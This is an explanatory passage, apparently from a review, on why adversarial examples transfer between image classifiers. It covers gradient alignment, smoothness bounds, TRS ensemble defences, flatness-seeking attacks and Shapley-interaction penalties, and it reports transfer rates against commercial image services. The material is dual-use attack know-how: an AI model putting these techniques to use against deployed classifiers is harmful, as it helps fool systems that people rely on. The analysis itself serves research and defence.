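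Suppose an image has only two pixels, the source's gradient is (3, 4), the target's is (4, 3) and ε = 0.1. Both gradients have length 5. The attacker's step is 0.1 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.06, 0.08), which raises the target's loss by 0.06 × 4 + 0.08 × 3 = 0.48. A direct attack would raise it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.50, so the transferred attack achieves 96% of the direct attack's increase. Now suppose the target's gradient is (4, −3). The same step changes its loss by 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. A direct attack would still raise this target's loss by 0.50, so it is as vulnerable as the first target, but the source's gradient doesn't help the attacker find that attack.

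The ratio equals the cosine only under the ℓ2 norm. In the second case, the fast gradient sign method would change both pixels by 0.1 and raise the target's loss by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, compared with 0.7 for a direct attack. Perpendicular gradients can therefore allow some transfer under the ℓ∞ norm.

The cosine is the same whichever model is the source, yet transfer is often stronger in one direction. This is consistent with the derivation, because the increase in the target's loss also depends on the size of the target's gradient. If the target's gradient is (8, 6), the attack from the first model raises the target's loss by 0.96, while the reverse attack raises the first model's loss by 0.48.

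### Small cosines in many dimensions

A cosine that would be small in a two-pixel example can be large for a real image, which has many more dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. The cosine between two random directions in that space has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. Real gradients are not uniformly random, so chance may produce somewhat larger values, but even a cosine of 0.1 between the gradients of two unrelated networks would be surprising.

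Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured a mean cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10. That is an angle of about 82 degrees, which is close to perpendicular, but the cosine is nearly eight standard deviations from the mean of zero for random directions. The same reasoning somewhat weakens the earlier finding by Yanpei Liu and co-authors that the gradients of ImageNet networks are almost perpendicular. For images of 150,528 numbers, the standard deviation is only 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.02 would be just as far from chance.

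In the linear approximation, a transferred attack with a cosine of 0.141 needs about seven times the budget of a direct attack to raise the loss by the same amount, but direct attacks on ordinary networks need very little. In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked several ensembles, which are groups of networks whose predictions are combined, on CIFAR-10. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01 per pixel left three of the ordinary ensembles with about 2% accuracy. The common benchmark budget of 16/255, or about 0.063, is six times as large, and at that budget Zhang and colleagues found that 90.6% of the examples made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the attacks use the ℓ∞ norm, but it suggests that a small shared component is enough for transfer when the budget is large.

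### Three measurements and two experiments

Demontis and colleagues proposed three quantities that should predict transfer:

- **Gradient size**, S, is the length of the target's loss gradient. For an ℓ∞ attack, the right length is the sum of the absolute values.
- **Gradient alignment**, R, is the cosine derived above.
- **Loss variability**, V, is the variance of the source's loss at a given point when the attacker retrains the source on different samples of the same data, V = E[L²] − (E[L])².

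The third quantity is included because an attack climbs the loss surface of one source model. If that surface has many small peaks whose positions depend on the training sample, the attack may stop on a peak that the target does not have. S and V can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

Their first experiment used 8s and 9s from MNIST. In each of ten repetitions, they trained target models on 5,900 digits and source models on 5,900 different ones, then attacked 1,000 test digits with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 5. The models were linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge regression, small neural networks and random forests. Each had a high-complexity and a low-complexity version, which differed mainly in regularisation, the training penalty on complicated functions.

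The low-complexity versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool when attacked directly. They also had lower loss variability, and when used as sources they produced examples that transferred better. Both differences were significant at p < 0.01 for all five learning algorithms that the gradient attack could handle. With ten repetitions, a two-sided binomial test gives a p-value that low only if the same version wins every time. Attacks from low-complexity sources did about as well when the source was trained on only a fifth of the digits.

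Demontis and colleagues found that alignment between the source and target models' gradients correlated with the similarity between the perturbation made on the source and the one made directly on the target. It also correlated with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. The first is almost guaranteed by the method, because an ℓ2 attack on a nearly linear model is a step along the gradient, so two such steps must be as similar as the gradients are. The second is the better test because the error rate counts the target's mistakes. But a correlation across pairs of models doesn't show whether alignment causes the transfer or only accompanies it.

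Random forests have no gradients, so the theory does not apply to them directly, yet small perturbations made on other models fooled them easily. The researchers found one tree node that classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross at least one such threshold on every path through a tree. This supports the earlier guess that random forests misclassified so many of Katzir and Elovici's examples because the forests are easy to fool.

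The second experiment used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app was represented as a list of features, such as permissions and suspicious web addresses, each marked present or absent. The team kept the 5,000 most informative features and let the attacker add up to 30 of them to a malicious app without removing any, so that the app would still work. The main results held. Low-complexity sources again transferred better, though for logistic regression and neural networks the p-value of 0.02 corresponds to their doing better in nine of ten comparisons. Random forests were now much more robust, because an attack that changes only a few features rarely affects every tree.

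These experiments cover an unusually wide range of models, but every task had two classes and the neural networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 50 or 200 units. The strongest result is that adversarial examples transfer better from less complex source models, though the training choice that sets complexity affects gradient size, alignment and variability together.

### What smoothness adds

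The cosine describes the two gradients at the unaltered image. A large network's gradient can change considerably before the perturbation reaches its full length. Keeping one more term in the approximation gives

L_t(x + δ) ≈ L_t(x) + δ·g_t + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. If no eigenvalue of H is larger than σ in absolute value, the last term can be at most ½σε². In the two-pixel example, with ε = 0.1, a σ of 10 allows an error of 0.05. A σ of 100 allows an error of 0.5, as much as the whole gain from a direct attack. The "perpendicular" target could then be fooled after all, and the well-aligned one could resist.

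Low gradient alignment guarantees low transfer only if the losses are also smooth. Yang and colleagues illustrated this with two decision boundaries that run close together but zigzag at right angles to each other, so the two models' gradients are perpendicular at most points. A perturbation that crosses one boundary will still nearly always cross the other.

They turned this argument into lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer. Zhang and colleagues revised the lower bound, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on the data in place of a limit over the whole input space. For an untargeted ℓ2 attack, their corrected proof gives

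P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_s + γ_t) − [ε(1 + α) − c_s(1 − α)] / (ε − c_t) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_t)] · √(2 − 2S_min)

Here transfer means that both models classify the clean image correctly and the adversarial example incorrectly. The terms are as follows:

- α is the largest probability that the attack fails on the source.
- γ_s and γ_t are the two models' error rates on clean images.
- S_min is the lowest cosine between the gradients on any image. The square root is the distance between the two gradients after scaling both to length 1, so it is 0 for identical directions and about 1.41 for perpendicular ones.
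- c_s and c_t estimate how far along its gradient an image must move before each model changes its label. To find this distance for one image, take the loss of the likeliest wrong label on the adversarial example, subtract the loss of the correct label on the clean image, and divide by the gradient's length. For c_s, subtract an allowance of ½σ_sε² for curvature before dividing, and take the smallest result over all images. For c_t, add ½σ_tε² and take the largest. The bound requires c_t to be below ε.

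A smoother source model has a smaller σ_s and therefore a larger c_s, which raises the bound. Better gradient alignment also raises it. Both effects are as expected, but they don't show that the bound guarantees any transfer.

Take the most favourable case, in which the attack always fools the source and neither model makes mistakes on clean images. All of α, γ_s and γ_t are then zero, and the bound is positive only if

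c_s − c_t > ε √(2 − 2S_min)

An image that moves a distance ε advances at most ε along the gradient, so c_s is at most ε. If c_t is zero, the lowest cosine has to exceed 0.5. Zhang and colleagues report mean cosines between their ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks for many combinations of training methods. The highest mean is 0.224, and the lowest cosine on any image must be smaller than the mean.

With a cosine of 0.141, the right-hand side is 1.31ε, so c_t would have to be below −0.31ε. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a negative c_t means that on every image, the target gives a wrong label a higher probability after the attack than it gave the right label before the attack. The bound would then guarantee transfer only if the target had already failed on every image.

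The bound is uninformative even when the source and target are the same network, where the cosine is 1 and every successful example transfers. c_s uses the smallest distance and subtracts the curvature allowance, while c_t uses the largest distance and adds it, so c_s cannot exceed c_t and the bound cannot be above zero. The original bound for targeted attacks has the same problem. These bounds are more useful as a list of factors that could matter than as predictions of a transfer rate.

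The upper bound in *TRS* for targeted attacks is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_s + ξ_t) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²]

where ξ_s and ξ_t are the models' average losses on clean images, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen label on a clean image, B is the largest gradient length, S_max is the highest cosine, and β limits how fast the gradients can change. It holds only while the denominator is positive, which means small budgets. Going from identical to perpendicular gradients lowers the factor that multiplies εB from 2 to 1.71. Shrinking the gradients can reduce that term much further. In this formula, then, alignment has a modest role beside gradient size and smoothness.

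### Training networks to have different gradients

Yang and colleagues also changed the gradients deliberately. Their method, Transferability Reduced Smooth training, trains the networks of an ensemble together and adds two penalties to the usual loss. For networks F and G, the added terms are

λ_a |cos(∇L_F, ∇L_G)| + λ_b max(‖∇L_F‖ + ‖∇L_G‖)

The first penalty pushes the two networks' gradients towards a right angle. It uses the absolute value of the cosine because minimising the cosine itself would make the gradients point in opposite directions and the networks disagree. The second penalty is meant to make the losses smooth. It takes a maximum over a small neighbourhood around each training image because a penalty at the image alone would not stop the loss from curving nearby. The constants λ_a and λ_b set the strength of each penalty.

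On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.02, the ensemble trained with only the first penalty, for low gradient alignment, classified 56.1% of images correctly after a single fast gradient sign step. After 50 steps of projected gradient descent, it classified none correctly. Making the gradients perpendicular at the training images offered some protection against a single step, but not against an attack that recomputed the gradient at each step.

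With both penalties, accuracy under the 50-step attack was 50.5% at a budget of 0.01 and 15.1% at 0.02. When the smoothness penalty was applied only at the images, accuracy was 15.7% and 0.5%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 93.0% with the full method, 73.4% with the local smoothness penalty and 0.0% with low alignment alone. In further tests that varied the penalties, both mattered, the smoothness penalty slightly more.

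These figures come from attacks that had full access to the ensemble, so they measure transfer only indirectly. Yang and colleagues therefore made examples on each network in an ensemble and tried them on the others. Direct attacks still worked on the individual networks, but few examples transferred between them. Transfer stayed high in ensembles trained by GAL, an earlier method that also penalises similar gradients but does not encourage smoothness. The full method also resisted examples made on separate, ordinary ensembles. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.4, it kept more than 85% accuracy, against 20.2% for the next-best ensemble. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.06, it kept more than 25%, while every other ensemble fell below 6%.

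This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training objective and transfer fell. It also shows fairly clearly that low alignment at the clean images is not enough to prevent transfer. The role of smoothness is less certain because the second penalty applies to the length of the gradients, not to the Hessian, so it makes each network less sensitive to any perturbation as well as smoothing its loss. Less sensitive targets would resist transferred examples even if their gradients still changed sharply between nearby inputs.

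### Why slightly robust source models work well

A smoother target model tends to make transfer harder, but a smoother source model seems to make it easier. One sign of this is that adversarial training with a small perturbation budget produces better source models than ordinary training, although a large budget can produce worse ones. Zhang and colleagues explained this pattern as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment.

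They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a range of adversarial training budgets and three random seeds for each. They measured smoothness by the average largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is lower for smoother models, and alignment by the average cosine similarity between the model's gradients and those of each target. As the training budget grew, the eigenvalue dropped steeply and then levelled off, while alignment fell gradually throughout. A small budget therefore made the model much smoother with only a small drop in alignment, while larger budgets reduced alignment further and added little smoothness.

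Adversarial training makes the loss smoother because it minimises the largest loss near each training image, which is the loss at the image plus the most that a small perturbation can add. If the image is at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and a perturbation of length ε can add at most about ½σε², where σ is the largest curvature of the loss at the image. In that case, training penalises σ directly, and more heavily for larger ε.

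Transfer to commercial services also rose and then fell as the source model's adversarial training budget increased. With attacks of 8/255, 18.6% of the examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled Alibaba's image classifier, compared with 35.0% when the source had adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 15.6% with a budget of 5. The corresponding rates on Baidu's service were 30.0%, 38.2% and 22.2%. On Amazon's, the differences were small at 8/255, but at 16/255 the rates were 13.4%, 24.0% and 16.0%.

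Zhang and colleagues suggested that alignment falls because adversarial training adds images that do not resemble natural data, so the source learns from a different distribution than the target. To test this, they changed the training data in other ways. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, Cutout hides part of an image, and label smoothing replaces each single-class label with probabilities spread across the classes. All four reduced alignment on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, Cutout made little difference, but the other three reduced alignment substantially.

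Results with label smoothing indicate that a smooth source model is not enough for good transfer. Label smoothing made the source smoother on both datasets but greatly reduced gradient alignment, and transfer got worse. For attacks of size 8/255 from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, mild label smoothing lowered the transfer rate from 71.4% to 44.8%.

Penalties that smooth the source without changing its data provide the opposite case. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' measurements for ResNet-18 sources and a normally trained VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10. The input-gradient penalty reduces the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, and the Jacobian penalty does the same for the gradients of the network's scores. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours parameters whose neighbours also have low loss, so it is meant to flatten the loss with respect to the parameters rather than the image.

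| Training of the source | Mean cosine with target | Transfer at 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3 | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6 | 93.2 | 99.7 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 65.8 | 91.3 | 98.3 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3 | 94.1 | 99.7 |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1 | 96.6 | 99.9 |

The input-gradient penalty left the cosine at the clean image almost unchanged, yet transfer at 8/255 rose by more than 20 percentage points, so alignment there cannot explain the rise. At 4/255, the source with the Jacobian penalty, which is better aligned, transfers better than the one with the input-gradient penalty by ten percentage points, but the order reverses at the two larger budgets. This roughly matches the theory, which predicts that the gradient's starting direction matters most for a short step and that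 how well the gradient keeps its direction matters more for a longer one.

The correlations across all their CIFAR-10 sources show the same tendency. At 4/255, the transfer rate correlated with alignment at 0.86 to 0.92, depending on the target, and with smoothness at 0.42 to 0.61. At 16/255, the ranges were 0.59 to 0.82 for alignment and 0.70 to 0.77 for smoothness. A regression on both factors explained 77% to 92% of the variance in transfer on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette.

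The fits are impressive, but the data points are networks from a limited set of training methods, and each method changes much more about a network than its gradient alignment and loss smoothness. A rival explanation for why attacks transfer well from slightly robust source networks is that mild adversarial training changes which features of the data those networks use.

Smoother sources did not always transfer better. On CIFAR-10, SAM transferred better than the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons, although its loss was less smooth. On ImageNette, it did worse in 11 of 12. Zhang and colleagues thought this partly conflicted with Demontis and colleagues' advice to use strongly regularised sources. Combining SAM with one of the input penalties generally gave the best results on both datasets, presumably because SAM improved alignment and the penalty improved smoothness.

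SAM also improved vision transformers, which are often weak source models. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ViT-B/16 fooled six ImageNet models between 23.8% and 50.0% of the time, depending on the target, while those made on a SAM-trained version succeeded between 40.5% and 75.2% of the time. However, the ordinary version was also pre-trained on a larger dataset and used strong data augmentation, so SAM may not account for the whole difference.

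### Flat regions around the adversarial example

A smooth source model has a loss that curves gently around natural images. An attacker can also leave the source unchanged and search for an adversarial example in a flat region, where the attack would still succeed if the example moved slightly. Such an example should also fool another model if switching models has an effect similar to that small movement.

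Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, gave this idea a theoretical basis. They treat the attacker's source models as K random draws from a distribution of possible models, and the target as a draw from another distribution. The risk R of an example x̂ is its average attack loss, which is high when the attack fails. With high probability over the choice of source models,

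R_target(x̂) ≤ R_K(x̂) + [max R_K(x̂ + e) − R_K(x̂)] + D/c₁ + c₂r + confidence term

R_K(x̂) is the risk on the attacker's K source models. The bracketed term is the sharpness, the most the risk can increase when the example moves by e of length at most ρ, and it is small in a flat region. D measures how differently the source and target distributions respond to examples that fool the sources, and r is the largest average risk such an example may have on the source distribution. c₁ and c₂ are constants. In the simplest version, D is the largest gap between the average attack losses on the two distributions, and the term c₂r disappears.

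The derivation has two steps, and flatness enters only the first. The attacker tests an example on K models but wants it to work on the whole distribution they came from, and flatness helps to guarantee that it will. The second step, from the source distribution to the target distribution, adds the term D, which depends on the models and which the attacker cannot measure without access to the targets. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the source is a ResNet-50 and the target is a ViT. Flatness can show that an adversarial example will work on other networks like ResNet-50, but the only reason to expect it to work on the ViT is that D is small. The theorem therefore assumes the similarity between different kinds of network that is needed to explain transfer.

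The confidence term also limits the guarantee. It grows with the number of pixels and shrinks with the number of source models. For CIFAR-10 and a loss between 0 and 1, if ρ numerically equals the perturbation budget, the term exceeds 1 with 500 or fewer source models, so the bound holds trivially for any example. A larger ρ reduces the term, but then the example must stay effective over a wider region.

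Zheng and colleagues' attack, based on the theorem, works with far fewer models. At each step, it finds the small change that would most weaken the adversarial example on each source model, then updates the example to succeed despite that change. It also uses source models with different weaknesses to try to reduce D. In tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of ImageNet-style photographs, it outperformed 23 earlier attacks, and both the search for flatness and the variety of source models contributed.

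The test of the flatness component changed the search but not the networks, which makes it more direct than a comparison between differently trained sources. It still does not completely isolate flatness, because the spoiling movements also make the attack use gradients from points around the example. This could improve transfer by averaging out quirks of the source, even if the final example were no flatter. The same effect could explain MEF's lead in the 2026 benchmark. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare examples that differ in flatness but come from attacks that sample the same number of neighbouring gradients.

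## The game-theoretic view: interactions between perturbed pixels

Two perturbations of the same size can transfer differently between the same two models, so the models' similarity cannot explain the difference. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) proposed that a perturbation transfers poorly when its pixels depend heavily on one another to fool the source model. For example, some perturbed pixels may form an edge that has no effect if a few of them are missing. They measured this dependence using cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members.

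### Perturbed pixels as players

The players are the n perturbed pixels, and Ω is the set of all of them. A coalition S is any subset of Ω, and δ⁽ˢ⁾ is the perturbation with every pixel outside S reset to zero. The value of a coalition is how far it pushes the source model towards an error:

v(S) = max over y′ ≠ y of h_y′(x + δ⁽ˢ⁾) − h_y(x + δ⁽ˢ⁾)

Here h_y is the model's score for the correct label, so v(S) is the margin by which the strongest wrong label beats the correct one. This margin is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. The clean image has value v(∅), and the full adversarial example has value v(Ω).

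The Shapley value φ(i) gives each player a share of the total gain, v(Ω) − v(∅). If the players join one at a time in random order, φ(i) is the average amount by which the value rises when player i joins:

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The Shapley interaction index extends this to pairs. It first treats players a and b as a single player, whose two members always join together, and computes that player's Shapley value. It then subtracts the Shapley value that a has when b never plays, and the one that b has when a never plays. Written out in full, the result is

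I_ab = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! · [v(S ∪ {a,b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions that contain neither a nor b.

Suppose there are only two pixels, a and b, and the values are 0 for the empty coalition, 1 for each pixel alone and 3 for both. The pair contributes 3 as a single player, and each pixel alone contributes 1, so the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Equivalently, a adds 1 when b is absent and 2 when b is present, and the interaction is the difference. With a joint value of 2 the interaction would be 0, and below 2 it would be negative.

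With more than two players, the index averages the bracket over contexts, which are the possible sets of other players present. Suppose we add a third pixel, c, and the value is 1 for c alone, 2 for c with either a or b, and 3 for all three. With c present, the bracket equals 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. The contexts with and without c have equal weight, so I_ab falls to 0.5.

### The average interaction of a real image

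A pair of players among n has 2ⁿ⁻² possible contexts, far too many to check for an image. Wang and colleagues needed only the average interaction over all pairs, and most of the terms in that average cancel:

average I = 1/(n − 1) · average over i of [v(Ω) − v(Ω∖{i}) − v({i}) + v(∅)]

The cancellation works because Shapley values always add up to the total gain. The other players share a gain of v(Ω) − v({i}) when i is always present, and v(Ω∖{i}) − v(∅) when i is always absent. The difference between these gains is the sum of i's interactions with the others. In the three-pixel example, the bracket is 0 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c, so the average interaction is −1/6. The three pairwise interactions, computed separately, are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which also average −1/6.

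The formula needs 2n + 2 evaluations of the model, which is still about 301,000 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. The team therefore divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and treated the 256 patches as the players, which reduces the number to 514 but ignores interactions within a patch. Even that is too slow to repeat at every step of an attack, so when they used the interaction in an attack, they drew 32 random groups of 32 patches and computed v(Ω) − v(Ω∖B) − v(B) + v(∅) for each group B. This measures how strongly an eighth of the perturbation interacts with the rest.

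For small perturbations, the interaction has a simple meaning. If the value is the loss and we approximate it to second order, the constant and linear terms in the bracket cancel, leaving

I_ab ≈ δ_a H_ab δ_b

where H is the Hessian. If each pixel's interaction with itself also counts, the total is δᵀHδ, which is twice the curvature term from the gradient-based account. Low interaction is therefore closely related to smoothness along the perturbation. In a linear classifier with two classes, every interaction is zero.

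### Interactions grow with the number of steps

Wang and colleagues first showed that a multi-step attack produces larger interactions than a single-step one. Comparing two steps with one shows why. Let g be the loss gradient at the clean image and α the step size. After a first step of αg, the gradient is approximately g + αHg, so the two steps add up to α(2g + αHg). A single step of twice the size gives 2αg. Substituting each perturbation into δᵀHδ gives the two-step attack an additional 4α³‖Hg‖², which cannot be negative because ‖Hg‖² is a squared length, plus smaller terms. The additional term arises because the second step follows the curvature, which the interaction measures.

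Their proof for any number of steps leaves out the sign and clipping operations of real attacks, treats the entries of the Hessian as much smaller than 1, drops higher-order terms, and matches the sizes of the two perturbations only roughly. In measurements on a ResNet and a DenseNet with ImageNet photographs, where the sizes did match, multi-step perturbations again tended to have larger interactions.

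Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a cleaner version of the proof in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They assumed an exactly quadratic loss and a multi-step attack with infinitely many tiny steps whose sizes add up to β. A single step of size β multiplies every component of the gradient by β, while the multi-step attack multiplies the component along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by (e^(βλ) − 1)/λ. With β = 1, that factor is 1 for a direction without curvature and about 3.2 when λ = 2. The multi-step perturbation therefore points more towards the strongly curved directions, and it has larger interactions even if the two perturbations have the same length.

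Earlier experiments had found that multi-step attacks transfer less well than single-step ones (the 2026 benchmark found the same). Wang and colleagues combined the two findings into the hypothesis that perturbations transfer less well when their pixels interact more strongly. They reasoned that strong cooperation between pixels is a sign of overfitting to the source model.

By the 2020 paper's approximations, a simplified form of momentum removes only half of the extra interaction that multiple steps create, so a single-step attack should still have the lowest interactions and transfer best. In the benchmark, however, the ten-step momentum attack transferred better than the single-step attack, which often failed to fool even its source model. Interactions can therefore be a useful guide to transfer only among perturbations of similar strength.

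### Measuring the correlation

To test the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201 to generate perturbations for images from the ImageNet validation set. They tested the ResNet perturbations on the DenseNets and vice versa. They varied the interactions by changing the form and weight of a penalty on the perturbation's size, and they stopped every attack at the same ℓ2 norm. They computed the average interaction on the source model and measured transfer by how much the perturbation raised the target model's margin in favour of a wrong label, rather than by how often the target's label changed.

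They report a negative Pearson correlation between the two quantities. Zhang and colleagues found it again on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and called it strong. All six of the earlier paper's authors also co-wrote the later one, so the second result is not an independent replication.

Each data point in these correlations is an average over all the test images for one attack setting. Averaging removes the variation between images, so the correlation for individual adversarial examples could be much weaker. The settings also differ in ways other than their interactions. For example, a penalty based on the fifth power of each pixel's change discourages large changes to single pixels more than a quadratic penalty does.

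The 2020 paper also compared the plain multi-step attack with two attacks that transfer better. The skip gradient method (SGM) relies more on the gradient through a network's skip connections, which carry activations past some of its layers. The variance-reduced (VR) attack, introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2018, averages the gradient over randomly noised copies of the image. The table gives the average interaction of each attack's perturbations on four source models.

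| Attack | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain multi-step | 0.422 | 0.926 | 0.909 | 0.784 |
| SGM | −0.012 | 0.037 | 0.395 | 0.308 |
| VR | 0.097 | 0.270 | 0.242 | 0.137 |

SGM and VR both have much lower interactions than the plain attack on every source model, as the hypothesis predicts. Comparing SGM with VR is a harder test, since both transfer well. In 18 of the 26 source-target pairs for which the paper gives transfer rates, the attack with the lower average interaction transferred better. The exceptions include four of the six pairs with ResNet-152 as the source, where VR transferred better although its interactions were higher. So the measure distinguishes the two stronger attacks from the plain one more reliably than it ranks them against each other.

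To support the comparison, Wang and colleagues also proved, using approximations like those above, that VR and a modified momentum attack lower the average interaction. For SGM, they relied on an analogy with dropout, the random removal of units during training, which earlier work had shown to reduce interactions.

### Penalising interactions during the attack

If low interaction helps transfer, an attacker could aim for it directly. Wang and colleagues changed the attacker's objective to

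maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · (average interaction of δ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 1 for ResNet sources and λ = 2 for the others, a budget of 16/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, and 100 steps. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that each target mislabelled, first without the penalty and then with it. The ensemble consists of ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, so in its row ResNet-152 is one of the source models.

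| Source | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 28.0 → 42.3 | 34.7 → 48.5 | 26.6 → 44.9 | 17.9 → 30.1 |
| VGG-16 | 45.2 → 64.4 | 51.8 → 69.5 | 40.3 → 53.7 | 31.7 → 48.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 59.6 → 85.1 | 65.4 → 86.0 | 29.4 → 56.4 | 23.9 → 49.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.3 → 85.2 | 88.6 → 95.3 | 35.5 → 62.4 | 29.1 → 56.2 |
| Ensemble | 99.9 → 94.1 | 96.8 → 94.0 | 67.6 → 80.6 | 59.1 → 78.4 |

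These are large gains, and the rates rose as λ increased. The penalty also helped against three adversarially trained targets, where it raised the rates from 5.4–10.5% to 14.7–29.8% with ResNet-34 as the source. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the main experiment three times on 1,000 photographs, with different starting perturbations or randomly sampled patches. For example, the rate from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4 rose from 36.5% to 63.7%, compared with 37.6% to 63.0% in the first paper.

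The penalty sometimes lowers a rate that is already close to 100%, as in the ensemble row. Adding it to SGM on DenseNet-121 also reduced transfer to the closely related DenseNet-201 from 98.5% to 94.3%, but raised transfer to Inception-v3 from 64.6% to 77.4%. The penalty seems to trade some of the perturbation's strength against the source and similar models for strength against more distant ones.

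The absolute rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Perturbations from some attacks transfer best at an intermediate step, so for each image the team chose the step that worked best on the other images, based on the target model's answers. A real attacker might not have those answers. The team chose steps this way both with and without the penalty, so the method of choosing doesn't by itself explain the gains.

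Wang and colleagues also made perturbations from the interaction term alone, without the classification loss. They used ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 as sources, tested seven target models, and compared the results with random noise in which every pixel changed by the full 16/255. They describe the transfer as moderate and suggest that these perturbations weaken the interactions that the model relies on to recognise the image.

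There may be a simpler explanation. For a sampled group of patches B, minimising the interaction means maximising v(Ω∖B) + v(B) − v(Ω), because v(∅) is constant. The first two terms are the source model's margins in favour of a wrong label when only part of the perturbation is present. The "interaction-only" objective therefore still rewards fooling the source model with partial perturbations, so the penalty may change more than interactions.

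### Why low interaction might help

The 2020 paper offered overfitting as an intuitive explanation for the negative correlation. Zhang and colleagues tried to derive the correlation from the model's predictions for the wrong labels. Their argument begins with the theorem that, for a single-step attack with the usual cross-entropy loss, interactions are smaller when the source model spreads its remaining probability more evenly over the wrong labels.

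Suppose, for example, that two models classify images as cat, dog or horse, and that in each model the gradients of the three scores are perpendicular and of length 1. For a photograph of a cat, the first model gives these classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the second gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For a single-step perturbation of length 1, the total interaction δᵀHδ is 0.48 on the first model and 0.36 on the second.

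To get from balanced predictions to transfer, they add two assumptions about the target model:

- For any given category, different networks learn partly similar visual concepts.
- Different networks usually disagree about which wrong labels are the second and third most likely.

An attack on the first model will weaken "cat" and strengthen "dog". Under the second assumption, the target may rank "horse" as the most likely alternative, in which case the push towards "dog" is partly wasted. An attack on the second model doesn't strongly favour any one wrong label, so more of its effect comes from weakening "cat", which should also work on the target under the first assumption.

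The argument is plausible, but only the link between balance and interaction is a theorem. The link between balance and transfer is informal, and Zhang and colleagues say that a mathematical analysis of transfer is ill-defined without knowing how the source and target differ. The argument's first assumption also includes the similarity between networks that makes transfer possible, which the flatness theorem assumes too.

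The second assumption fits badly with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that models often agree on the wrong label for an adversarial example. Balanced predictions also don't always help, since label smoothing encourages them but reduced transfer in the experiments on slightly robust source models. Zhang and colleagues add that balance matters only among labels similar to the correct one, and that perfectly uniform predictions would harm transfer. This makes the idea more realistic but harder to test, because the best amount of balance is no longer specified.

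### The twelve methods

The 2022 paper's main addition is an attempt to show that twelve methods for improving transfer all reduce interactions, although their inventors had other aims. The table summarises the support for this claim for each method.

| Method | What it does | Support for lower interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum | Carries part of each step into the next | Proof for a simplified update rule |
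| Linear backpropagation | Ignores activation functions when computing gradients | Proof for two classes |
| Adversarially trained source | Replaces the source model | Proof for the average over images |
| Patch-wise attack | Moves perturbation that exceeds the budget to neighbouring pixels | Proof for two classes |
| Intrinsic adversarial attack | Tunes the source so that its adversarial examples lie farther from natural data | Proof for one step, using balanced predictions |
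| Reverse adversarial perturbation | Searches for a flat region of the loss | Proof for infinitely many small steps |
| Intermediate-level attack | Strengthens an existing change in a middle layer | Proof for perturbations of equal ℓ2 length |
| VR | Averages gradients over noisy copies | Proof for one step, assuming that noise balances predictions |
| SGM | Relies more on skip connections | Analogy with dropout |
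| GhostNet | Randomly alters the source's units and skip connections | Analogy with SGM and VR |
| Feature distribution attack | Attacks through small networks attached to a middle layer | Argument that shallow networks are more linear |
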